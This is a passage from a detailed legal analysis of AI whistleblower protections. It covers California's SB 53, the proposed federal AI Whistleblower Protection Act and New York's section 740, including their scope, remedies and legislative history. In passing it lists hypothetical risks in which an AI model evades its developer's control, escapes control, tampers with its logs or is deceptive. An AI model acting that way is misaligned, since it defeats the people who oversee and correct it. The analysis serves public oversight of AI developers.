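- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, and harm caused by a model together with other software if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

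The covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities "pose a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" as a result of such a risk. Under this wording, a financial loss that endangers no one probably doesn't qualify, even if it exceeds $1 billion.

Under SB 53, covered employees may report a risk that has not yet led to any harm. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation that investigated the law, published a table showing that it gives no protection before harm occurs, which is wrong for these employees. The mistake probably comes from the law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which require harm. That list determines what companies must report and which employees are covered, but it does not limit what a covered employee may report.

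Section 1107.1 is narrower than section 1102.5 in some respects. It does not mention relatives of whistleblowers, employees whom the company fires because it expects them to report, or employees whose job is to report problems, although that last group includes most covered employees. A court might read some of these protections into it, but this is uncertain. However, section 1107.1 has no exception for trade secrets, so a covered employee who hands over test results seems to be in a stronger position than a colleague who relies on section 1102.5 alone.

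### Whom a covered employee may tell

A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asks whether "the Attorney General" means the state or federal attorney general. The answer makes little difference, because the federal attorney general is a federal authority and the law lets covered employees use the state attorney general's whistleblower hotline.

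It is less clear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority". Section 1102.5 protects testimony to any public body holding a hearing or inquiry, but only testimony about violations of law. SB 53 has no equivalent protection for testimony about lawful dangers, so a covered employee who told a state legislative committee about a dangerous but lawful model would risk having no protection. Neither law protects someone who goes to the press.

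The Office of Emergency Services is a strange omission, since it receives the companies' own incident reports. The omission seems to result from amendments to the bill. In the July 2025 version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), companies and whistleblowers would both have reported to the attorney general. Later amendments moved the companies' reports to the emergency office but left whistleblowers' reports with the attorney general. Either office may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

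California's existing hotline law requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, as the committee's analysis explains, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. The Institute for Law & AI's criticism that the state's channels have no confidentiality requirement is therefore not quite right. But nothing guarantees the reporter's anonymity after the initial review, when investigators might start asking the company questions that only a few people could have prompted.

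### Contracts, notices and the internal channel

A frontier developer may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. A separate clause forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting violations under section 1102.5, whose ban mentions only rules, regulations and policies.

OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements, if used today, would violate SB 53 to the extent that they kept a covered employee from going to the attorney general. SB 53 would still allow a promise not to criticise the company in public. As the Public Press points out, the chapter doesn't forbid a company from taking back equity. It also doesn't mention former employees.

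Developers must tell covered employees about their rights. They can keep a notice posted in every workplace, give new covered employees an equivalent notice and periodically remind those who work remotely. Otherwise they must send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure that the employee acknowledges it. A company that chooses the yearly notice has to decide who its covered employees are, so receiving one is good evidence that the company considered the recipient covered. A posted notice doesn't show whom the company considers covered. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* says developers must notify all employees, which is broader than the statute but would be a sensible policy.

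Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken, so the channel has to allow two-way communication without identifying the employee. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses.

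The monthly updates may be the channel's most useful feature for a government. An employee who hears for three months that the company is still reviewing her concern has a better reason to go to the attorney general and can give a clearer account when she does.

The channel also has weaknesses. The law requires the process to be "reasonable" without defining the term, so a company could let its own lawyers run it. Nor does the law forbid a company from working out who made a report, which may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she has a claim for retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe it. If her belief was honest but unreasonable, SB 53 would not protect her if the company identified and fired her.

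### What a whistleblower can win

SB 53 divides the burden of proof in the same way as Sarbanes-Oxley, so the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated the employee the same way if she had not made the report. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide to California employment law, notes that the California Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that claims under section 1102.5 follow that statute's own framework, which sets the same standard for employers.

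Lawsuits are slow, so the provision on injunctions may matter more than the burden of proof. An employee can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether the employer's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the court orders the company to rehire a fired safety tester, she may regain access to the systems that worried her, and officials would again have a source inside the company. The employer can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

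The court may make the employer pay a whistleblower's legal fees, but it is less clear what else she could recover. Luskin criticises the law for not spelling out back pay or damages, while the Institute for Law & AI and Greenberg Traurig both assume damages are available. They are probably right, since SB 53 expressly preserves other remedies under state law, but an employee would have to litigate the point. Luskin also notes that the law leaves arbitration agreements intact, so an employer may be able to move the dispute out of court.

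Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. These penalties do not cover retaliation. Section 1102.5 sets a penalty for retaliation of up to $10,000 per employee, paid to the employee. By its wording, that penalty applies only to violations of section 1102.5, and section 1107.1 sets no amount. A company that punishes a covered employee for reporting a danger that breaks no law may therefore face a lawsuit from the employee but no fixed penalty.

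### What the legislature cut, and who wanted it cut

In September 2024, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. SB 53 started out much smaller. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, describes a version that consisted mainly of whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. That version protected any employee who reported a "critical risk". The committee had received no timely opposition. The bill's sponsors, three advocacy groups, argued that company contracts could in practice keep employees from taking a safety concern to the government, and that dangerous behaviour might not be illegal in a nearly unregulated industry.

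By July Wiener had added the transparency duties, and industry groups were opposing the bill or asking for amendments. Legislators then rewrote dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September, according to the Public Press. The whistleblower provisions changed as follows:

| | July 2025 draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report a catastrophic risk | Employees and contractors | Covered employees |
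| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Origin of the harm | One "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | One incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model carries out or assists an attack | The model attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Outside evaluators | Developers may not use contracts to stop them reporting | No protection |

The change to the casualty threshold was the only important one in whistleblowers' favour. Elsewhere in the bill, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

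The public record shows who took part in the negotiations but not who asked for each cut. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators on 11 September that the final amendments came from talks with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team over trade secrets and bad publicity. Wiener's office acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a trade group, and said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Anthropic publicly supported the bill, including its whistleblower protections. Nothing shows that it asked for the narrower version.

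Wiener said shortly after the bill passed that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his spokesperson declined to name the people involved. The legislature withheld any direct correspondence with his office. When he summarised the amendments for the committee on 11 September, he mentioned that the whistleblower protections would also cover smaller models (though only those of frontier developers), but not that contractors and most employees had lost the right to report dangers that broke no law. The committee's written analysis did mention the removal of contractors. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

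The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still objected to the whistleblower section after the cuts. They argued that California already had robust whistleblower laws with a clear test, whether the conduct was illegal, and that researchers would disagree about what counted as a "specific and substantial danger". The concern about disagreement is fair. Their argument about existing law relied partly on the claim that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of dangers to public health or safety, but that statute covers fraud and securities violations.

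### Objections to the narrow version

Most criticism of the final law concerns the 50-casualty threshold. The Institute for Law & AI observes that a covered employee who foresaw 49 deaths would apparently have no protection, and that some other states, including New York, set no such number. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that had supported an early draft, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball. She overstated the problem, because the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, not proof of a death toll. Dangers worth reporting from a biological weapon or a model that escapes control would often involve more than 50 casualties anyway.

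The threshold matters more for smaller harms. At the September hearing, Wiener said that cases of chatbots encouraging children to kill themselves might or might not fall within the bill's definitions. Under the final text they almost certainly don't, so an employee who foresaw such a case would have to find a violation of law to report.

The requirement that the harm come from a single incident causes a similar problem. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if a model contributed to hundreds of deaths in different places over several months, its developer's employees might not be able to report the risk as catastrophic. SB 53 doesn't define "incident" and tells courts to interpret the law liberally, which could support a broader reading. But the legislature removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct," and an employer's lawyer would cite that removal to argue for a narrower one.

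The change to the cyberattack wording may narrow the definition more than either number does. The definition covers only attacks a model carries out without human oversight, so it excludes a model that criminals direct to attack a hospital network, however many people that threatens. It also excludes a model that plans attacks on infrastructure for someone who has jailbroken it.

The definition of a covered employee is vague. Read broadly, it includes everyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident. Read narrowly, it includes only the safety team, or only the members of that team who deal with catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

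The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges a rationale for limiting who is protected. The people responsible for these risks are best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. An attorney general's office with little AI expertise would benefit more from ten careful reports than from a hundred anxious ones. Gandhi instead argued that if too many people were protected, more of them might use the protection unfairly against companies, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets.

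The argument about expertise is reasonable, but an engineer who runs the training systems may be the first to notice a model tampering with its logs, and she may not be "responsible" for any risk. She could tell a covered colleague, who could report it, but section 1107.1 would not protect her for telling them. The argument about trade secrets seems weaker. Covered employees can report only to officials and inside the company, and their reports are exempt from public records requests, so letting more employees use the same channels would pose much less risk to trade secrets than Gandhi implied.

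Contractors lost all protection for reporting dangers that break no law, although some may still be able to argue that they are employees. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that people who work full-time for one company on long contracts could do so. Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers to check their contractors' practices as well as their own, because California defines employment broadly.

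Outside evaluators have the least protection. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and AIWI founder Koch consider them best placed to oversee models because they don't face the same conflicts of interest as employees. They note that a developer's nondisclosure agreement can forbid evaluators to tell a regulator what they found. The July draft would have banned such agreements where they prevented evaluators from reporting to the authorities, but that text was deleted. Restoring it would solve only part of the problem, because the draft, as the committee summarised it, did not forbid a developer to stop working with an evaluator that reported.

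SB 53 offers a partial substitute. A large developer must publish how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, so the developer's employees can report it for misdescribing the evaluators' role. An evaluator's staff might rely on section 1102.5 if their employer fired them for reporting a violation, since the section does not require the violation to be the employer's. Neither provision helps an evaluator who finds something dangerous but lawful.

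Ganz and Koch complain more broadly that the law puts the burden on the wrong people. Developers must summarise their assessments, but they have no duty to report the specifics of a catastrophic risk, or to update a published assessment when they discover a new risk. An employee who wants the state to know has to risk her career to report it. This criticism is mostly right, although companies do have to reveal some information before harm occurs, through the duty to report deceptive models and the regular summaries on internal use.

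### Since January 2026

The Institute for Law & AI found that, as of 26 January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and that OpenAI was the only large one. xAI has probably become a large developer since then, because SpaceX now owns it and the revenue test includes affiliates. The true list is almost certainly longer, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use. Anthropic, in its letter supporting the bill, described it as governing "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". Employees of companies below the 10^26 threshold are protected only by section 1102.5 and any other general laws that apply to them.

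The whistleblower chapter had not changed by mid-2026. A June 2026 copy of the California Labor Code's *§ 1107* (2025) lists no amendments, and Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to revise the law. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Court challenges under President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws could still overturn the whole law.

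According to Ganz and Koch, the attorney general's office said it was hiring an AI expert. They connect this to an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't say how many people answered, and a unanimous result often means a small sample. Still, an employee with that view has little reason to use even a well-protected channel.

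Outsiders cannot easily tell how employees have used the law so far. Companies do not have to publish the notices they give their staff, and employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. Retaliation lawsuits would normally create public records, but arbitration agreements may keep some disputes out of court.

From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. These will be the first official figures. They may leave out reports to federal authorities and reports of violations from employees who are not covered, so a low number would not mean that insiders had stayed silent. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing similar figures on critical safety incidents at the same time.

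## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. Under SB 53, only covered employees of frontier developers may report a danger that breaks no law. S. 1792 would give a similar right to nearly everyone in the United States who works with AI for pay, and would let them report to Congress as well as to an agency.

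### What a worker could report

The bill protects reports of two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a failure or lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. Emerging technology is technology that roughly matches or exceeds the state of the art at the time of the lapse. A lapse can qualify even if it breaks no law and nothing has been stolen. For example, an engineer who finds that hundreds of colleagues can copy the weights of her company's newest model could report it immediately. The same report about a much older model might not be protected, even if a thief could still do harm with that model.

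An "AI violation" is either of the following:

- a violation of federal law that relates to the development, deployment or use of AI, or that someone commits in the course of it;
- "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill covers reports of lawbreaking only if the law is federal. An employee who tells an agency that her company has broken its own SB 53 framework is reporting a breach of state law, so she would have to rely on California's section 1102.5 unless she could also point to a danger.

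The danger clause in S. 1792 has no casualty threshold, no single-incident rule and no list of qualifying harms. SB 53 almost certainly doesn't protect an employee who foresees that a chatbot will encourage a few teenagers to kill themselves, but S. 1792 probably would if she had specific evidence and the company was ignoring the danger. The clause also covers national security, so a worker could report that a model helps a hostile military without showing a threat to public health or safety.

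S. 1792 protects reports of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. This is a little narrower than the description by Sayidali and colleagues, who say the bill protects anyone who discloses such a danger. Civil servants can report the danger itself under the 1989 Act. Suppose a tester discovers that an unreleased model gives expert help with a pathogen, and she calls the FBI before her managers have read the results. The company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. She would answer that she reasonably expected a bad response, but the bill protects a reasonable belief about "conduct", which suggests something the company has already done or neglected. If she waits until her managers decide to release the model anyway, her legal position is much stronger, but officials have less time to act.

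One reason for the narrower wording is that safety testers look for dangers as part of their job, and an agency has little use for a report on each one the company is already fixing. But a government that mainly wants early warning would do better with the civil service wording, which Congress could adopt by deleting a few words.

The phrase "substantial and specific" is less of a problem. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used it for decades, and that courts have not taken it to mean a worker must wait for a catastrophe. The phrase would probably exclude a general fear that AI is moving too fast, but logs showing what a particular model did should qualify.

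Luskin describes the test for a mistaken report as good faith, but the bill uses the stricter "reasonably believes", as Sarbanes-Oxley does.

### Who would have protection

The bill defines a "covered individual" to include employees, former employees, independent contractors and former independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues write that a later version of the proposal improves on the original by adding contractors, but the sponsor's summary in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) mentions only current and former employees.

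The bill defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to a start-up, a data-labelling firm or a hospital that uses a diagnostic model, as well as to OpenAI.

The bill would give former workers protection they lack under SB 53. It forbids blacklisting, as well as discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". A former employee would have a plausible claim if a company shut her out of share sales because she had written to a senator. In 2024, OpenAI threatened to shut out a man who would not sign its exit papers.

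The bill would only partly protect outside evaluators. It would protect a freelancer whom a developer pays to attack its model, because she is the developer's independent contractor. It would protect an employee of an evaluation organisation against retaliation by that organisation, but probably not by the developer. If the developer responded to her report by cutting off the organisation's access to its models, she would still have her job and would probably have no claim. An unpaid evaluator would have no employer under the bill.

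Workers could report to a supervisor, to a colleague with authority to investigate or act, to the attorney general or "the appropriate regulatory official", to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or to any member or committee of Congress. Sarbanes-Oxley specifies federal agencies, but S. 1792 omits the word "federal", so it seems to include state agencies, such as the California attorney general's office. It also protects people who testify or help in an investigation by an agency or by Congress. Like the other statutes, it does not protect disclosures to the press.

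### From a firing to a judgment

The bill borrows its procedure from the aviation whistleblower law of 2000, known as AIR21. A claim would go through these steps:

1. The worker files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. AIR21 allows 90 days from the retaliation. The department notifies everyone named in the complaint, including the employer.
2. The department investigates, using the same split burden of proof as under Sarbanes-Oxley. Under AIR21 the department can order the employer to take the worker back while the case continues.
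3. If the department has made no final decision after 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, she can sue in a federal district court, where either side can have a jury.
4. A worker who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay she has lost, with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The department or the court can add any other appropriate remedy.

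The Legal 500 says the bill proposes a six-year time limit, which could easily mislead workers because it applies to the lawsuit, and a worker can't sue unless she has first complained to the Labor Department. If she relied on the six years, she could miss the deadline for that complaint and lose her claim in the fourth month. The bill also limits the lawsuit to three years from when the worker knew, or should have known, the important facts, so someone who knows at once why she lost her job seems to have three years to sue.

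The bill also has an apparent drafting slip. It applies AIR21's burdens of proof to complaints at the Labor Department but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not repeat them for suits in court. A judge would probably apply the same burdens, since the suit continues the same dispute, but an employer would have a reason to argue for the ordinary civil standard. Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence.

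Back pay may be a poor measure of what an AI worker loses, because it is unclear whether it would include unvested shares. If it doesn't, double back pay would mean double salary, and the worker would have to recover the value of the shares as compensation.

No agreement can waive the rights in the bill or force a worker into arbitration or mediation before she seeks relief. This is a clear advantage over SB 53, which does not restrict arbitration agreements. It also helps governments, because complaints in federal court are normally public, so officials who never received the original report could learn of the danger from the complaint.

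The waiver ban also does less than SB 53. It voids waivers but doesn't forbid companies to write them, fine companies that do, or require companies to tell staff about their rights. A void clause could still intimidate a worker who has never heard of S. 1792. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements, which helped prompt the bill, may have intimidated workers too.

### The bill's path through Congress

Republican senators Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley introduced S. 1792 with Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. MeriTalk reported that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, both of California, would lead the House companion bill, which became H.R. 3460.

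The Senate sent the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which handles employment law. Grassley does not chair that committee, so he could not schedule a committee vote on his own bill. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the signatories, which include whistleblower organisations such as the National Whistleblower Center, AI policy groups such as Encode AI, and labour, consumer and youth groups, but no AI companies. The groups argued that employees, not regulators, had consistently been among the first to warn of technological risks, often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal.

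In June 2026 sponsors Grassley and Coons submitted protections nearly identical to those in S. 1792 as Senate amendment 6115 to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The only difference in coverage they describe is the addition of contractors, but S. 1792 already includes them.

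Submitting an amendment does not put it into the bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists many amendments to the defence bill, all of which the Senate "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that they wait until a senator calls them up, and most are never called up.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a measure without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The bill was still pending in November. The Legal 500 reported the attempt but gave no objector's name or reason, so it is hard to judge whether the obstacle was the bill's substance, its breadth, or only the use of a shortcut.

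Congress had still not settled the final defence bill at the start of December, so the fate of the whistleblower protections was open. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still trying to attach controls on chip exports to the bill. Negotiators from the two chambers can add or drop provisions at this stage, and support in both chambers does not guarantee that a provision will survive. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee doubted that major reforms to the military's right to repair its own equipment would survive, although both chambers' bills contained provisions on the subject.

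The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The old Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs unless the protections pass as part of the defence bill. The new majority may be receptive, since half the original sponsors are Democrats and Democrats want to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Those investigations will need witnesses, and S. 1792 would protect an engineer who testified about a dangerous but lawful model much better than current law does.

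But the new majority has not agreed on how to handle AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. An AI whistleblower bill could stall for the same reason, since it concerns both labour and technology committees.

### The larger federal drafts and state law

S. 1792 contains no clause that would preempt (override) state law, so SB 53 and the other state protections would remain in effect. Two broader federal proposals might displace them.

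In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It combined safety rules for frontier developers with provisions on research, schools and jobs. Its section 113 has the same title as the core of S. 1792, "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers". Obernolte was due to lead the companion bill to S. 1792. Sayidali and colleagues credit the federal proposals with a reasonable-belief standard, protection for reports inside and outside the company, and a ban on arbitration clauses that workers sign before a dispute. They say this applies to the Great American AI Act only "to an extent", and consider S. 1792 the strongest proposal.

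The same draft would preempt state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, unless Congress renewed the ban. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the ban would cover what developers do before deployment, but not state rules on how people use AI or general privacy, consumer and civil rights statutes. According to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

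The effect on a Californian employee would depend on which protection she relies on. Section 1102.5 is a general employment law and should survive. It protects reports of violations of both federal and state law, so if federal duties replaced those in SB 53, she could report breaches of the federal duties instead. She might also have more to report. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The federal draft counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, any loss of control of a model, and any failure of its risk-mitigation measures, even if no one is hurt.

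SB 53's right to report dangers that break no law is more vulnerable to preemption. An employee could argue that this part of SB 53 regulates employment and not model development, but it relies on definitions elsewhere in the law. If it were preempted, she would have only whatever Congress enacted in its place, and Congress could enact preemption without the whistleblower section. Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into 11 bills by House committee jurisdiction. The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act, and employment protections don't naturally belong to that committee.

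By November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. Her new version would preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. That would be safer for whistleblowers, but "less stringent" is hard to apply when a state law is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. For example, SB 53 has a high casualty threshold but requires companies to run an anonymous channel.

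Anthropic wrote its own draft federal bill, which leaked. The fullest criticism comes from Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. He says the draft would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents, which would undo most of the AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the preemption language.

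Removing the state duties would indirectly weaken protection for whistleblowers, whatever that draft offers them directly. Without those duties or matching federal ones, a company that hid a serious incident might not be breaking the law, and section 1102.5 would then no longer protect a California employee who reported it.

Anthropic's draft would also make the government more dependent on insiders. According to Wiblin, only the Commerce Secretary could seek an order to stop a model's training. The Secretary would have to show a federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent and explain specifically how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Officials would probably struggle to do this even once without evidence from people who work with the model, so the bill should include strong whistleblower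 protections.

### Awards for information

S. 1792 would compensate workers for retaliation but, unlike the SEC's program, would not pay them for useful information. Luskin explains that Congress usually offers awards only once it has set standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. The reason is partly practical. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what the government collects in large cases, but without AI rules there are no fines to share.

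A federal safety law could change this. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act draft had penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a developer that broke the rules for a month could owe $30 million. Even a 10% share for the whistleblower would be $3 million, more than the nearly $2 million in equity that Kokotajlo put at risk. Awards that large would reassure a well-paid engineer more than double back pay, because she would not have to prove retaliation to receive one and because she may never work in the industry again.

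Awards drawn from fines would reward the wrong reports if the aim is early warning. A danger that breaks no law produces no fine, so a tester who reported it would get nothing, while a colleague who reported a late filing might receive a large award. Such awards could also tempt employees to wait while the violation and the penalty grow. Congress could avoid both problems by letting an agency pay fixed sums from its own budget for information that turned out to be important. That would cost public money, and an official would have to judge the value of a warning when the harm never occurred.

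The False Claims Act already lets a person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and receive part of the money recovered. An employee might be able to use this law if her company lied about a model's safety tests to sell the model to a federal agency, but not if the company sold it only to private customers.

### Other gaps

The danger clause already covers some of the breaches of internal safety protocols that Luskin wants Congress to add to the bill. If a company skips a test that it promised to run after an earlier version of the model showed dangerous abilities, it has arguably failed to respond to a danger. The clause would not cover a rushed test of a model that nobody had reason to think dangerous, which is closer to what happened with GPT-4o. Luskin's amendment would cover both, but it might also discourage companies from adopting ambitious protocols.

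The bill would not create or name an office to receive reports, and no federal agency has general responsibility for AI safety, so a worker would have to guess who "the appropriate regulatory official" is. The Great American AI Act draft would give a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, which would evaluate models and analyse audit reports. Its staff would probably understand a technical warning better than an FBI field office would. But the centre writes voluntary standards, so an employer could argue that it is not a "regulatory" agency. If Congress wants warnings to go there, it should add the centre by name to the bill's list of recipients.

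### Trade secrets, false alarms and lawsuits

Companies worry that the bill would expose their secrets. It would let a worker take information to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and not all of their offices are equipped to protect it. Reports of security vulnerabilities are especially sensitive, because a good one explains how to steal the model. The bill's supporters can reply that it protects only a "lawful act" and doesn't cover leaks to the press or to competitors. A worker who illegally copied files would have difficulty claiming protection.

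That reply is also a problem for whistleblowers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity only to people who report a suspected violation of law. S. 1792 calls a failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation", but it does not make the failure illegal. A tester who gives an agency her company's test results about a lawful danger might have no trade-secret immunity, and her employer could argue that handing them over was unlawful. She would be safer describing the danger in general terms and letting the agency demand the results, if it has the power to. Congress could address both sides' concerns by extending the immunity to reports under S. 1792 and sending the most sensitive ones to a single secure office.

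False alarms are a fair concern, since researchers disagree about which AI risks are serious. Business groups raised this concern against SB 53, which protects far fewer people. The reasonable belief standard and the requirement that the company has failed to respond screen out the worst reports, but they don't help an agency sort the rest. If several hundred reports arrived in a year, some honest but mistaken, an office without AI expertise could easily miss the important one. This is a better reason to name a competent office than to protect fewer workers.

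The objection about lawsuits is stronger, because the bill is broad. It covers any employer and protects reports of any federal violation committed during the "use" of AI. A worker who complained that scheduling software had left staff underpaid for overtime might have a claim under a law meant for dangerous technology, and lawyers could add such claims to ordinary dismissal cases. The bill excludes common commercial products with AI inside, such as word processors and map navigation, but plenty of workplace software falls between those products and frontier models. The Labor Department would screen complaints first, but the penalty for frivolous ones is a weak deterrent, since under AIR21 the department can make the worker pay at most $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

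Limiting the bill to frontier developers, as SB 53 does, would remove most of these cases, but it would also exclude evaluation organisations, data-labelling firms and smaller AI companies, whose staff may see dangers that the largest developers miss. Congress could keep the danger and security clauses for everyone and apply the lawbreaking clause only to companies that develop AI. That would exclude the overtime dispute and keep nearly all the warnings a government would want.

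## General whistleblower laws that reach AI companies: New York and the European Union

New York and the European Union have whistleblower laws that cover workers in every industry. In several respects, these laws protect AI workers better than SB 53 does. But they apply mainly to people who work in New York or the EU, and most frontier AI research happens in California.

### New York's Labor Law section 740

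Until 2022, New York's section 740 usually protected a private-sector worker only if her employer had broken a law and the violation also endangered public health or safety. The state then made either condition sufficient. According to Debevoise's *New York Significantly Expands Employee Whistleblower Protections* (2021), the law now covers violations of any statute or regulation, as well as practices that affect public health and safety.

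Section 740, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (2022), protects a worker who reports employer conduct that she reasonably believes poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It therefore protects a tester in Manhattan, whatever her job title, who reports that her company has lawfully released a model that helps people make biological weapons, whereas in California only a covered employee would be protected for such a report. Section 740 also has no casualty threshold like SB 53's, and the Institute for Law & AI reads it as covering significant harm to even one person.

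The danger must still concern health or safety. In a 2011 ruling under the older text (available on Leagle), a New York court found that an employer's alleged failure to check its workers' immigration status was not a substantial and specific danger. A tester with logs of a model planning an attack on a hospital network should have no difficulty showing such a danger.

Section 740 covers current and former employees, and individual independent contractors who have no employees of their own. It therefore protects a freelancer whom a developer pays to attack its model, while SB 53 does not. But the report must concern an activity, policy or practice "of the employer". An employee of an outside evaluation firm who reports the developer would be reporting her employer's client, so section 740 probably doesn't protect her.

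Workers may report to a supervisor or to a "public body", which includes courts, police, government agencies at every level, Congress, state legislatures and their staff. A researcher in New York can therefore report a danger to a member of Congress or a state legislative committee even if the company has broken no law. SB 53 may not protect either report, and neither law protects reports to journalists.

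Under New York's law, a worker has two years to sue and can have a jury trial. The court can order the employer to rehire her, repay lost wages and benefits, cover her legal costs and pay a penalty of up to $10,000. It can add punitive damages if the violation was "willful, malicious or wanton", which would deter a large company more than the penalty.

Section 740 is otherwise weaker than SB 53. An employer has a defence if it acted for reasons other than the employee's whistleblowing, and the statute doesn't state that it needs clear and convincing evidence of those reasons. A court may make the employee pay the employer's legal fees if it finds that her claim had no basis in law or fact. The section also has no clause against contracts that forbid reporting. An employee could argue that a threat to enforce such a contract is retaliation, but she would have to win that argument in court.

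### Telling the employer first

Section 740 has a condition that SB 53 lacks. Before going to a public body, a worker must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer "a reasonable opportunity" to correct the problem. She may skip this step in five situations:

- There is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
- She reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to concealment or the destruction of evidence.
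- The conduct could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor.
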